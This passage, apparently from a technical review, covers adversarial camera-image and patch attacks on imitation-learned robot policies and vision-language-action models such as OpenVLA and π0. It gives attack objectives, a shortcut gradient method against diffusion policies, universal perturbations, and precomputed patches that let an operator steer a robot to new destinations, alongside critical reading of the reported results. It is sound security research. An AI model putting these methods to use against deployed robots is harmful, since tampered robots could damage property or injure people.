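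If the encoder causes this sensitivity, policies that share a pretrained encoder probably share the weakness, even if they control different robots. The randomness of a diffusion policy would also offer little protection, because the same disturbed features guide every denoising step.

### How errors grow in a closed loop

The T² bound on closed-loop errors, mentioned earlier, comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let q be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's in situations that arise while the demonstrator is in control. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Then

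$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2 q$$

where π̂ is the trained policy and π* is the demonstrator. The square appears because there are T opportunities for a first mistake, and each mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar situations where it may go wrong for all the remaining steps.

In a task that lasts 30 seconds at ten actions per second, T is 300. If q = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 90 out of a possible 300. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be about 0.3. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight. In some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the length, though in many it grows more slowly.

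The bound counts an action as wrong unless it matches the demonstrator's exactly. That suits a choice between a few buttons in a video game, but a network will practically never reproduce a steering angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, for a simple class of smoothly changing functions, a learner with n examples can reduce its average error to about 1/n and still fail to match exactly with probability 1. With q = 1, the bound becomes T², which is more than the highest possible cost and therefore uninformative.

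They look instead at whether a disturbance fades. In a system they call exponentially stable, each step multiplies the effect of a disturbance by roughly a fixed factor ρ, which is less than 1. If the robot is exponentially stable under the trained policy, the error on the task stays within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task lasts. But someone who has only the recordings may have no way to ensure this stability.

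Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem describes a family of tasks in which the system is stable both on its own and with the demonstrator in control. Consider any learning method that produces smooth policies without memory, and with either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. On at least one task in the family, its error after H steps is at least proportional to

$$1.05^{H}\times(\text{training error})$$

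until it reaches a ceiling. After 100 steps, the growth factor is about 130.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings, so the learner cannot distinguish them. The demonstrator's way of correcting a deviation in one system would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not match the demonstrations. Any smooth policy therefore either copies the demonstrations badly or makes small errors grow in one of the two systems.

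If the system may be unstable without control, like a pole balanced upright, the factor can be 2 per step. No method that learns only from recordings avoids this in every such system, even if the policy has a memory.

These are worst cases constructed for a proof, so they don't show that errors on robot arms usually grow this way. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult stable system, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies because the system settled by itself when nothing interfered.

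### Errors that an attacker chooses

All these results start from mistakes the policy makes on clean observations. The q in Ross and Bagnell's bound is the policy's error rate in situations the demonstrator encountered, which don't include altered images. If an attack changes the action at every frame, the policy's error rate during the attack is 1, however small q is.

An attacker also controls the direction of the errors. Suppose an arm's action is off by 2 millimeters at each step, and nothing corrects the position. If the errors point randomly left or right, the arm drifts by about 2 centimeters in 100 steps, because most of the errors cancel. If an attacker makes every error point left, the arm moves 20 centimeters. The errors add up over time steps in the same way that the pixel changes add up over inputs.

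Stability can limit the damage even from a deliberate attack. If a disturbance shrinks by 10 percent per step, and the attack shifts each action by no more than 2 millimeters, the displacement can never exceed

$$2+2(0.9)+2(0.9)^2+\dots=\frac{2}{1-0.9}=20\ \text{mm}$$

A single altered frame would leave the arm less than 1 millimeter off after ten steps. If disturbances grew by 5 percent per step instead, the same frame would leave it about 37 millimeters off after 60 steps. An error that is harmless on one machine can therefore ruin the task on another, even when both run the same network.

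The 20-millimeter limit holds only if the attack can't shift the action by more than 2 millimeters anywhere the arm may go. That is a strong condition, because the policy uses its camera to correct the arm's position, and the attacker controls the camera image. An attack might hide the displacement from the policy, or turn a correction to the right into another move to the left. The 10 percent recovery that engineers measured on clean images would then not apply.

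The effect of an error also depends on when it happens. A 2-centimeter displacement may do nothing while the arm crosses empty space, but it can make the gripper miss the object when it closes. An attacker can wait for such a moment, whereas random errors occur then only by chance.

### Recovery, replanning and longer action sequences

Errors need not build up if the robot can get back on course. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for this case. Suppose one wrong action raises the remaining cost by at most u if the demonstrator takes over right after it. If q is now the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTq. When the demonstrator could recover within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task. With u = 5 and the earlier figures for T and q, the extra cost is at most 1.5 instead of 90.

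It is hard to keep q small in those situations because ordinary demonstrations seldom include them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The current policy controls the robot at least part of the time, while the demonstrator supplies the right action for every situation that comes up. A new policy then trains on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats.

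The CARLA researchers used a simpler way to collect such examples, which was to inject noise into the expert's steering. Simchowitz and colleagues give some theoretical support for this method. Plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth in error, even in systems that would be unstable without control, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator keeps the system stable.

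Recovery data train the policy to correct the robot's position using clean images. They don't cover attacks that alter the image while the robot is still in the right place. So recovery data should help once an attack stops, or between altered frames, but they offer much less protection against an attacker who alters every frame.

The size of the error also depends on how often the policy takes a new observation. If each action is off by 2 millimeters, one altered observation displaces the arm by 2 millimeters when the policy replans after every action. If the policy carries out eight actions first, as the diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues typically does, the displacement can reach 16 millimeters before the policy can correct it. Frequent replanning therefore protects against an attacker who can alter only an occasional frame. It helps little if the attacker alters every frame, though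 it does leave less time to compute each perturbation. A policy that executes eight actions at a time, at ten actions per second, gives the attacker up to 0.8 seconds for each one.

Longer action sequences can be better at limiting the policy's own errors. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, a diffusion policy that executed one action at a time had smaller errors than ordinary behavior cloning. Executing sequences of four or eight actions reduced the errors further and stopped them from growing exponentially. The researchers attribute this to the stability of the system itself, because the policy cannot make things worse by reacting badly to its own small errors while a sequence runs. A car drifting toward the edge of the road does not come back by itself, so it would not get this benefit.

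The simulation did not include an attacker, so an action sequence length that works well on clean images may be a poor choice when someone is tampering with the camera. The best length under attack probably depends on how many frames the attacker can alter and on whether the machine settles when left alone.

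## How easily do altered camera images defeat small robot policies?

Researchers have attacked many robot policies trained on human demonstrations to do a single task, such as moving a can from one bin to another. Several groups publish such policies with their weights, which makes white-box experiments easy to run. The attacks often reduce the robot's success rate to zero, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the task and on whether the attacker has the exact policy that runs the robot.

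In 2024, Chen and colleagues released DP-Attacker, a set of attacks on diffusion policies. They knew of no earlier ones. Methods that worked on ordinary networks did not carry over easily, because a diffusion policy starts from random noise and runs its network many times to produce each action sequence.

### From noise to an action sequence

To train a diffusion policy, a program takes an action sequence that a demonstrator performed and adds random noise to it. The network receives the noisy sequence, the noise level and the camera image, and learns to predict the noise. In operation, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of what the network predicts:

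$$x_{k-1}=\alpha_k\big(x_k-\lambda_k f_\theta(x_k,k,o)+z_k\big)$$

Here x_k is the action sequence at noise level k, o is the observation, f is the network's prediction and z_k is a small amount of fresh noise. The numbers α and λ follow a fixed schedule. The last result, x_0, is the sequence the robot begins to carry out.

The random start helps when there are several good ways to act. In the earlier example of a box in the road, a network trained with squared error tends to output the average of left and right, which leads straight into the box. A diffusion policy usually steers to one side or the other, depending on its starting noise. Chi and colleagues list this as one of the method's advantages, and they reported an average improvement of 46.9 percent over earlier methods across 15 tasks.

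### A shortcut past the denoising chain

The obvious attack compares the final action sequence with a good one and computes the gradient of the difference with respect to the pixels. This requires backpropagating through every denoising step. With 100 denoising steps, a common setting, and 50 steps of projected gradient descent, one perturbation takes 5,000 forward and backward passes through the network.

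Chen and colleagues attack the noise prediction instead. They take a good action sequence a, add noise n at a random level k, and look for the perturbation that makes the network's prediction of that noise as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,n}\,\big\|f_\theta(a+n,\,k,\,o+\delta)-n\big\|^2$$

Each gradient now needs only one pass. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the action sequence *a* with the desired one and minimizes the error. The network then denoises toward that sequence as if a demonstrator had performed it in that scene. The search can also start from the unaltered image, because the noise prediction is never exact, so the gradient there is not zero. *DRIFT* (2026) applies a related idea to a large vision-language-action model.

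On the Lift task, in which an arm raises a block, an untargeted attack through the full denoising chain took about 70 seconds per perturbation and left the success rate at 100 percent. The same attack with a faster sampler, which uses eight denoising steps, took 6.5 seconds and left the rate at 90 percent. The untargeted version of DP-Attacker took 1.8 seconds and left the rate at 62 percent. Its targeted version took 1.3 seconds and left the rate at 2 percent, compared with 52 percent for the targeted attack through the full chain.

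The shortcut was also the stronger attack on Lift. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the policy generates its actions with some randomness. But on PushT, where a rod pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the policy scored 0.11 under targeted attacks by all three methods. The shortcut saves time, but it may be the stronger attack only on some tasks.

Even 1.3 seconds is too slow for an arm that replans every 0.8 seconds. A simulator can be paused while the attacker computes, but a real arm keeps moving. An attacker could save time by taking fewer gradient steps, but the attack would be weaker. On Lift, cutting the steps from 50 to 20 raised the policy's success rate from 66 to 80 percent, and with 10 steps it was 94 percent.

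### What the attack did in simulation

Chen and colleagues attacked 20 policies that Chi and colleagues had released. Besides PushT and Lift, the tasks were Can (moving a can between bins), Square (putting a square nut over a peg), Transport (two arms moving a hammer from one box to another) and Tool Hang (assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it). Half the policies used a transformer for denoising and half a convolutional network (CNN). The researchers ran each policy 50 times per condition, with a budget of 0.03. Their control was random Gaussian noise clipped to the same limit. In the targeted attacks, they tried to make the policy output a sequence of ones, which puts every number in the action at the top of its range.

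Computing a new targeted perturbation for every observation reduced success to 2 percent or less for all nine transformer policies that controlled arms. On the Can task, the policy trained on demonstrations from skilled operators succeeded 92 percent of the time on clean images, 88 percent with random noise and 0 percent under attack.

The CNN policies varied more. The same attack reduced success to zero on Can, Transport and Tool Hang, but one policy for Square still succeeded 54 percent of the time, and both policies for Lift succeeded every time. Chen and colleagues write that a disturbance of less than 3 percent can reduce performance from 100 percent to zero. This happened to one transformer policy for Lift, but a CNN policy trained on the same demonstrations was unharmed.

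Small differences in these results mean little, because a success rate near 60 percent over 50 runs has a standard error of about 7 points. Chen and colleagues' tables give 62, 66 and 68 percent for what appears to be the same untargeted attack on Lift.

A universal perturbation, which needs no computation while the robot runs, was often nearly as harmful. It left every transformer policy for Square, Transport and Tool Hang with a success rate of 4 percent or less. A perturbation made for one policy could also work on a policy with a different denoiser. On Can, one made for the CNN policy cut the transformer policy's success rate from 92 to 32 percent, while one made for the transformer policy cut it to 46 percent. The perturbation made for the transformer policy was less effective against the CNN policy, which still succeeded 78 percent of the time.

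Success rates alone give little evidence of whether an attacked policy's actions stay within the range of human ones, but Chen and colleagues also measured how close the policy's commands came to an attacker's target. At a budget of 0.06, twice their usual one, the commanded positions in Can came within 5 centimeters of a point fixed in advance. In PushT they came within 20 units, on a board that the paper describes as 1,024 units wide. These measurements support the idea that the attack misplaces the policy's actions. The attacked policy moved the gripper toward the attacker's point, whereas a demonstrator would have moved it toward the can, wherever it was.

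### Random patches do much of the damage

For a patch attack, Chen and colleagues put a thin 6-centimeter square with an optimized picture on the simulated tabletop, where it covered about 5 percent of the camera image. They also tried a patch of random noise, which separates the effect of the optimization from that of an unfamiliar object. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 runs.

| Task | Denoiser | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
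|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | CNN | 98 | 90 | 16 |
| Can | Transformer | 92 | 94 | 44 |
| Lift | CNN | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lift | Transformer | 100 | 90 | 82 |
| Square | CNN | 94 | 80 | 72 |
| Square | Transformer | 92 | 54 | 34 |
| Tool Hang | CNN | 80 | 56 | 48 |
| Tool Hang | Transformer | 86 | 12 | 2 |

On Square and Tool Hang, the random patch accounts for roughly two-thirds or more of the drop in success. It lowered the Tool Hang transformer policy's success rate by 74 points, and the optimized patch lowered it by only 10 more. The random pattern wasn't designed to cause errors, so most of the harm on these tasks is ordinary distribution shift, since the policies had never seen a patterned square on the table.

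The Can task is the exception, because the random patch did almost nothing there, while the optimized patch cut success by 82 points for the CNN policy and 48 for the transformer policy. This task therefore provides good evidence that an optimized patch can defeat a diffusion policy, and the other tasks provide much less.

The optimization also left out some of the variation a real patch would undergo. Chen and colleagues list scaling among their random transformations, but the range they give keeps the size fixed. They optimized the patch only for the side camera, although it was also visible to other cameras. They ran all of their experiments in simulation.

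### One perturbation against five kinds of policy

Diffusion policies are only one kind of imitator. Kalra and colleagues compared five kinds on Lift, Can and Square, and have since revised the comparison, with results that differ between versions. In the latest version, the policies choose their actions as follows:

- Plain behavior cloning outputs one action directly, by regression.
- LSTM-GMM keeps a memory of earlier frames, turns it into a mixture of bell curves over possible actions, and draws an action from that mixture.
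- Implicit behavior cloning (IBC) samples many candidate actions, gives each a score called an energy, and picks the one with the lowest energy.
- A diffusion policy removes noise from a random sequence.
- VQ-BeT picks a code that stands for a short stretch of motion and adds a learned correction.

The universal-perturbation method described earlier attacks all five, using whichever loss trained the policy. It starts with a perturbation of zero. In each pass through the demonstrations, it sums the gradients over all the images and then updates the perturbation. Pixel changes that raise the error in some frames but lower it equally in others cancel out, so the final perturbation consists of changes that raise the error across many frames. For diffusion policies, the loss is the error in the noise prediction, so the method uses the same one-step shortcut as DP-Attacker.

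Kalra and colleagues altered the images from both the front camera and the wrist camera, but not the joint readings. The attack budget was 16/256, or 0.0625, about twice that of Chen and colleagues. They ran each policy 150 times, from 50 starting positions with each of three random seeds. The table shows the success rates, in percent, before and after the attack.

| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
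|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| IBC | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| VQ-BeT | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

The paper's abstract reports that average task success fell by at least 65 percent. That figure averages over the five policies on each task, but IBC's success on Lift fell by only about 9 percent.

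The Lift averages also hide a lot of variation. The diffusion policy's 47 percent has a standard deviation of 34 points across the three seeds. If only the starting positions differed between seeds, chance would produce a spread of about 7 points. Something else probably changed with the seed, such as the perturbation or the trained policy.

### Is implicit behavior cloning robust?

Kalra and colleagues describe IBC as the most robust of the five. But on Can and Square, IBC almost never succeeds even with clean images, so an attack can barely lower its success rate. Its small losses on those tasks are therefore not evidence of robustness, which only the third task, Lift, can test.

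On Lift, IBC's success fell by 7 points, which is less than the standard deviation across seeds, so the attack may have had no effect. Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC's random sampling of actions protects it, or that its training, which contrasts the demonstrator's action with many alternatives, makes it less sensitive to a fixed perturbation. Random sampling alone seems an unlikely explanation, because LSTM-GMM also samples its actions and its success on Lift fell to zero.

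The attack may also be poorly suited to IBC. It raises the energy of the demonstrator's exact action relative to the sampled alternatives. If an action a millimeter away still has low energy, the policy can pick that one and lift the cube anyway. A better test would lower the energy of a chosen wrong action, so that the policy picks it over any action near the right one. Until someone tries such an attack, IBC's resistance to this perturbation on Lift doesn't show that it would resist a well-designed one.

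### Why harder tasks break more easily

With clean images, the diffusion policy succeeded at least 96 percent of the time on each of the three tasks. Under attack, it succeeded on nearly half its attempts at Lift but almost never at Can or Square. Kalra and colleagues attribute this difference to how much error each task allows. In Lift, the arm only has to grip a small cube and raise it above a certain height, so it can be slightly off and still succeed. In Square, it has to line up a nut with a rod, and a small error is enough to make it fail. Longer tasks with several stages also give an attack more chances to cause a failure.

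The margin for error cannot fully explain the results. The creators of the three tasks ranked Square as harder than Can. Yet when Chen and colleagues used an untargeted universal perturbation on CNN diffusion policies trained on skilled operators' demonstrations, the policy for Can never succeeded, while the one for Square still succeeded 62 percent of the time. Each task has its own policy and trained image encoder, and some of these networks may be more sensitive than others. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to measure how far each attack moves the action as well as how often the task fails.

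These results are a concern for practical robots, whose jobs are often closer to Square than to Lift. A manufacturer that tested only on easy tasks could overestimate its policy's safety.

Kalra and colleagues report only success rates, which don't show whether any single action was unseen or misplaced. But the attacked diffusion policy failed the Can task in all 150 runs, which the skilled operators who provided the demonstrations would be very unlikely to do. Even if an operator failed half the time, the probability of 150 failures in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁵.

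### When a perturbation works on another policy

Kalra and colleagues tested whether a universal perturbation made for one policy worked on another that had learned the same task. They also tried random noise within the same budget. Perturbations made for a diffusion policy were among the most harmful. The table gives success rates in percent, first under random noise and then under one of these perturbations. The diffusion row shows a gray-box attack on a separately trained diffusion policy, with 60 runs per result. The other rows show black-box attacks, with 90 runs per result.

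| Policy under attack | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 100 → 93 | 72 → 1 | 64 → 4 |
| LSTM-GMM | 41 → 16 | 83 → 11 | 41 → 0 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 → 97 | 99 → 0 | 96 → 12 |
| VQ-BeT | 100 → 100 | 93 → 50 | 68 → 22 |

The perturbation barely affected even a retrained diffusion policy of the same design on the Lift task, but it completely defeated the retrained policy on Can. Kalra and colleagues do not establish why. They list shared visual features and similar network designs, losses and task behavior as possible causes of transfer.

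Differences in how much error each task tolerates could alone produce this pattern. Suppose a perturbation pushes the gripper 10 millimeters off course under the policy it was made for, but only 4 millimeters under a retrained copy. If Lift tolerates an error of 8 millimeters and Can only 3, the attack on the original policy works on both tasks, while the attack on the copy works only on Can. The perturbation transfers equally well on both tasks, but judging by success rates, it would seem to transfer better on Can.

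The visual features could differ too. In Lift, the cube always starts in a small area at the center of the table, so a policy can do fairly well without locating it precisely. In Can, the can may start anywhere in a large bin, so every policy has to find it in the image. Separately trained Can policies may therefore learn more similar features than Lift policies do, which would make the same perturbation more likely to work across them. This is speculation, but researchers could check it by comparing the encoders' features.

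Knowing the type of policy helped an attacker less than one might expect. On the Can task, LSTM-GMM succeeded 48 percent of the time under a perturbation made for another LSTM-GMM policy, but 11 percent under one made for a diffusion policy. An attacker who doesn't know the robot's policy type could reasonably start with a perturbation made for a diffusion policy. VQ-BeT held up best on Can against that kind of perturbation, though one made for another VQ-BeT policy cut its success to 30 percent.

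Some of the reported harm has little to do with transfer. Kalra and colleagues report that black-box attacks reduce success on Lift by up to 88 percent. That figure comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95 percent on clean images to 11 percent with a perturbation made for IBC. Random noise alone reduced it to 41 percent, so only part of the drop can be attributed to the perturbation. Results for LSTM-GMM also varied greatly between seeds.

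These black-box attackers were also fairly well informed. They had a policy for the same task with the same cameras, and Kalra and colleagues computed the perturbations from that task's public demonstrations. An attacker facing an unfamiliar factory robot would first have to record or simulate similar demonstrations.

### Steering a robot with precomputed patches

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something in particular, but one of Jin and colleagues' earlier attacks on surgical robots turned a joint in a chosen direction. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that lets a person steer a robot to a new destination while its policy is running.

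They first compute four patches, one each for forward, backward, left and right. Each patch pushes the action along one axis, on average over many images:

$$\max_{\|p_c\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\frac{s_c}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat a_{t,d_c}(o,p_c)\right]$$

Here c is the direction, p_c is its patch, d_c is the axis of motion and s_c is +1 or −1. The inner sum averages the action along that axis over the H steps of the predicted sequence. The attackers compute the gradient through the whole denoising process, using samplers with few steps. Each patch takes about ten minutes, which isn't a problem because they make it before the attack.

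During the attack, a person watches the robot and holds down a key for the desired direction. The software inserts the matching patch into the camera stream. When the person lets go, the policy receives clean images again and returns to its usual task.

Yin and colleagues tried this on PushT, a simulated delivery drone, a simulated robot moving through a home, and a real wheeled robot in a corridor. The real robot, an iRobot Create 3, had learned from 30 drives by a human operator, covering about 98 meters in total. Its policy received the robot's position and images from a forward-facing camera, and issued commands eight times per second. With unaltered images, it reached its normal goal in all 20 trials.

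For each task, four researchers each tried ten times to steer the robot to a target that the policy had not learned to reach. They succeeded in all 40 trials on every task, including the 40 on the real robot. The method is reliable but may still fail occasionally, since a perfect score in 40 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 91 percent.

### The operator provides the skill

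Yin and colleagues applied each patch to recorded images and counted how often the action moved in the intended direction at all, which should happen about half the time by chance. It did so at least 98 percent of the time for PushT and the drone, but only 66 to 70 percent of the time for the simulated home robot, depending on how the policy generated its actions. Operators still reached the target every time, because they could see when a patch had pushed the robot the wrong way and press another key.

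Another PushT experiment shows the operator's contribution more directly. The rod drifted further and further from the intended line when the researchers applied one patch continuously for 150 steps, but the drift stayed small when a person could switch between the same patches.

In PushT, Yin and colleagues moved the target to four new places and ran the policy without any patch. It failed in all 40 trials, and its actions were nearly the same wherever the target was, so the policy had no hidden ability to pursue the attacker's goals. In the takeover trials, the skill came from the operator, who chose the destination, watched the robot, and used the patches to steer it and correct its errors.

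This also weakens the comparison with the paper's baseline attack, which never succeeded. The baseline trains each patch to make the policy act as it does when its target is moved. Since the policy does almost the same thing for every target, the baseline had no useful actions to copy.

The patches are conspicuous. Each covers a quarter of the image and can change pixels by up to 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. On PushT, such a patch shifted the action by 146 pixels on a board 512 pixels wide. With a limit of 16/255, close to that of Kalra and colleagues, the shift was only 13 pixels. A patch covering 11 percent of the image still let the operator steer but made the task difficult to complete. One covering 3 percent gave no usable control.

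The attacker needs the policy's weights, sample images from its training data and the ability to alter the camera stream as the robot moves. One robot was real, but its patches were inserted digitally, not printed and placed in front of the camera. Yin and colleagues describe their method as physically realizable in a table comparing it with earlier attacks, but they list physical patches as future work in their limitations. An attacker with this much access might also be able to send commands directly to the motors, unless the robot protects that link better than its camera.

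For PushT, the size of the shift suggests that the actions were misplaced, since 146 pixels is more than a quarter of the board's width and the demonstrators were all aiming for one fixed target. For the other tasks, the direction of the shift doesn't indicate its size, so the robots' final positions are better evidence. Demonstrators pursuing a different goal would have been unlikely to follow the robots' routes to the attacker's targets. But a person chose those routes, so they may look quite human to someone who doesn't know the robot's intended task.

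## Can a patch placed in the scene misdirect a large vision-language-action robot model?

Printed patches have made real robots running vision-language-action models fail most of their attempts at simple tasks. These models might seem harder to fool than the small policies that Chen, Kalra and their colleagues attacked, because developers train them on far more images and a written instruction specifies which object to handle. It is hard to know how much the optimized pattern contributed to the robots' failures, because several groups tested their real robots without a harmless patch for comparison.

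### From an image and an instruction to an action

OpenVLA, a frequent target, has about seven billion weights. Its image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel camera image into a 16-by-16 grid of squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A language model takes these vectors and the words of the instruction as input and predicts one bin for each of the seven numbers in the action.

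The encoder computes each square's vector from the whole image, so a picture in the corner can change the vector for a cup in the middle.

Several of the π models produce continuous actions. Like a diffusion policy, they start from random noise, but the network then outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the whole action sequence should change. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, write one step as

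$$a_{k+1}=a_k+\Delta\tau\, v_\theta(a_k,\tau_k,c)$$

Here a is the action sequence, v is the velocity, and c stands for the image, the instruction and the robot's state. The index τ runs from 0, where the sequence is noise, to 1, where it is ready to carry out. This method, called flow matching, adds no fresh noise at each step, unlike the diffusion method given earlier. The image affects the velocity at every step, so an altered image can change the whole path from noise to actions.

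There are two reasons to expect pretraining to help. An encoder trained on a huge number of varied photographs has processed plenty of posters, labels and clutter, so a patterned square on the table should disrupt it less than it disrupted some of Chen and colleagues' diffusion policies. The instruction also helps the model identify which objects it can ignore.

Both reasons apply to ordinary surprises, though, not to optimized patches. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) note that attacks on the internal vectors of image-and-text models generally work very well, and they expect VLAs to inherit this weakness.

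### Pushing an action to the far end of its range

OpenVLA's 256 bins make an attack slightly harder. Each bin is only about 0.007 wide on the action scale, so an attack that just makes the model choose a wrong bin may shift its choice to the next one, which would hardly change the arm's motion.

Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed three attack objectives that take the size or direction of the error into account. The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) computes an average over the bins, weighted by the model's probabilities, and pulls this average toward an extreme:

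$$L_{\text{UADA}}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{256}P^i_b\,\frac{b}{256}-y^i_{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

P is the probability that the model assigns to bin b for action number i, and y_far is the end of the range farther from the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator's action falls in bin 200, the attack lowers this loss by moving probability toward bin 1. A successful attack typically produces a misplaced action because of the limits on OpenVLA's bins.

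The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) treats the three position numbers as an arrow in space. With y as the demonstrator's movement and y′ as the movement under attack, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{UPA}}=\alpha\,\cos(y',y)+\frac{\beta}{\|y'-y\|}$$

The cosine is lowest when the arm moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the other term shrinks as the two movements get farther apart. The constants α and β set how much each term counts.

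The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) uses the model's cross-entropy training loss, but with a bin the attacker chooses as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues chose zero, which means no movement along the attacked axis.

They tested all three on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks in each of four groups, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks have several stages. They ran each task 50 times and placed the patch where it covered neither the robot nor any object. They made one set of patches from simulated recordings, using the OpenVLA version for the Long tasks. They made another set from BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots, using the general OpenVLA model.

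The columns below show failure rates in percent, averaged over the four groups of tasks, for attacks on the three position numbers. Both columns come from simulation, although the paper labels the second set "Physical".

| Patch | Made from simulated recordings | Made from real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary misclassification attack | 99.5 | 78.8 |
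| UADA | 100 | 100 |
| UPA | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| TMA | 100 | 86.6 |

Without a patch, OpenVLA failed 46.3 percent of the Long tasks, compared with 11.6 to 20.8 percent of the others. A reported failure rate of 100 percent therefore includes many runs that would have failed anyway. But the random patch added only about 5 percentage points to the failure rate, so almost all of the remaining increase comes from optimizing the patch.

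With patches made from simulated recordings, the ordinary attack already caused almost total failure, so the new objectives could add little. UADA did better than the ordinary attack with patches made from real recordings, which had to work in scenes quite unlike those used to make them. UPA did worse than the ordinary attack with both kinds of patch.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the attacked actions were from the demonstrators', as a percentage of the largest error possible within OpenVLA's range. When UADA targeted the three position numbers, the average was 17.9 percent for patches made from simulated recordings. The largest possible error is always at least half the range, so the average error was at least 23 bins. That is a large deviation, but they give no figure for the unattacked model, which also makes errors. It is also not known how much a second demonstrator would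 have differed from the first.

The targeted attack did less damage on some axes. Suppressing rotation about the x-axis caused 67.6 percent of runs to fail, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation. Suppressing movement along any one of the three position axes caused at least 99 percent to fail.

### Patches that look like robot arms

Some of the optimized patches resemble the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned from a narrow range of robots, seen from a few camera positions. Xu and colleagues also found arm-like patterns and attribute them to the image encoder. The arm fills much of almost every training image taken from the side, so the encoder may have become overly sensitive to its appearance.

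If this is right, the policy may respond to the patch as if part of its own arm were somewhere else, and correct for an error that doesn't exist. A person controlling the arm remotely would just see a picture lying on the table. The explanation is plausible but untested. An easy test would be to put an ordinary photograph of a robot arm on the table and see whether it does more harm than a photograph of something else. An arm-like texture could also just be the pattern that the encoder responds to most strongly, regardless of how the policy uses that response.

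### Attacking the representation alone

To compute their patches, Wang and colleagues needed all of OpenVLA's weights, as well as its action format. Xu and colleagues reduced this to the weights of the encoders, which turn images and words into vectors. Their attack, the embedding disruption patch attack, makes the image vectors as unlike their normal values as it can, without considering what the robot does as a result. One of its two terms is

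$$L_{\text{patch}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/s)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/s)}$$

where p_i is the vector for square i in the clean image, p′_i is the vector for the same square after the patch has been added, and s is a constant. The attack maximizes this loss. The loss is high when a square's clean vector resembles the altered vectors of other squares more than its own altered vector. The other term changes how closely the image vectors match the vectors for the words of the instruction.

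The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5 percent of the image. Xu and colleagues ran each of the 40 LIBERO tasks in simulation, 50 times with each of three random seeds. With the patch, OpenVLA failed every time. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with a second camera on the wrist, failed 64.8 percent of the time with the patch and 2.8 percent without it. π0 failed 46.1 percent of the time with the patch and 14.7 percent without it.

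For the models with two cameras, the attack used a separate patch pasted into each camera's image. A single printed patch can't show one pattern to the side camera and another to the wrist camera, so a physical version might be weaker.

This result is also relevant to the earlier question of whether the encoder is the weak part of a policy. Disturbing the encoder's output was enough to make OpenVLA fail, although later stages could still add to the damage.

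### Watching only the start of a run

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can see only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run and optimizes one fixed patch for the rest.

The researchers choose the patch's location from the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each square of the image. The patch covers the block of squares with the highest total attention, 42 by 42 pixels or 3.5 percent of the image. The optimization then shifts the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from its usual place and pushes the arm in whichever direction would bend its path most sharply.

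A patch made from 30 frames had an average attack success rate of 81.0 percent against OpenVLA over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 58.9 percent for a UADA patch made from the same frames. Each group had 1,000 simulated runs. Against Hume, another VLA, the average was 84.2 percent. With only ten frames, the success rate against OpenVLA fell to 33.4 percent on the Spatial tasks and 47.0 percent on the Goal tasks. Making a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

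These percentages are hard to compare with other groups' results. The paper defines the rate as the share of all attacked runs that fail, which would include failures the patch didn't cause. Yet it reports a rate of only 12.0 percent on the Long tasks for a UADA patch made from ten frames, while two other groups measured failure rates of 46 and 48 percent on those tasks for OpenVLA with no patch. The researchers may have started with a more reliable model, or counted only runs that would have succeeded without an attack.

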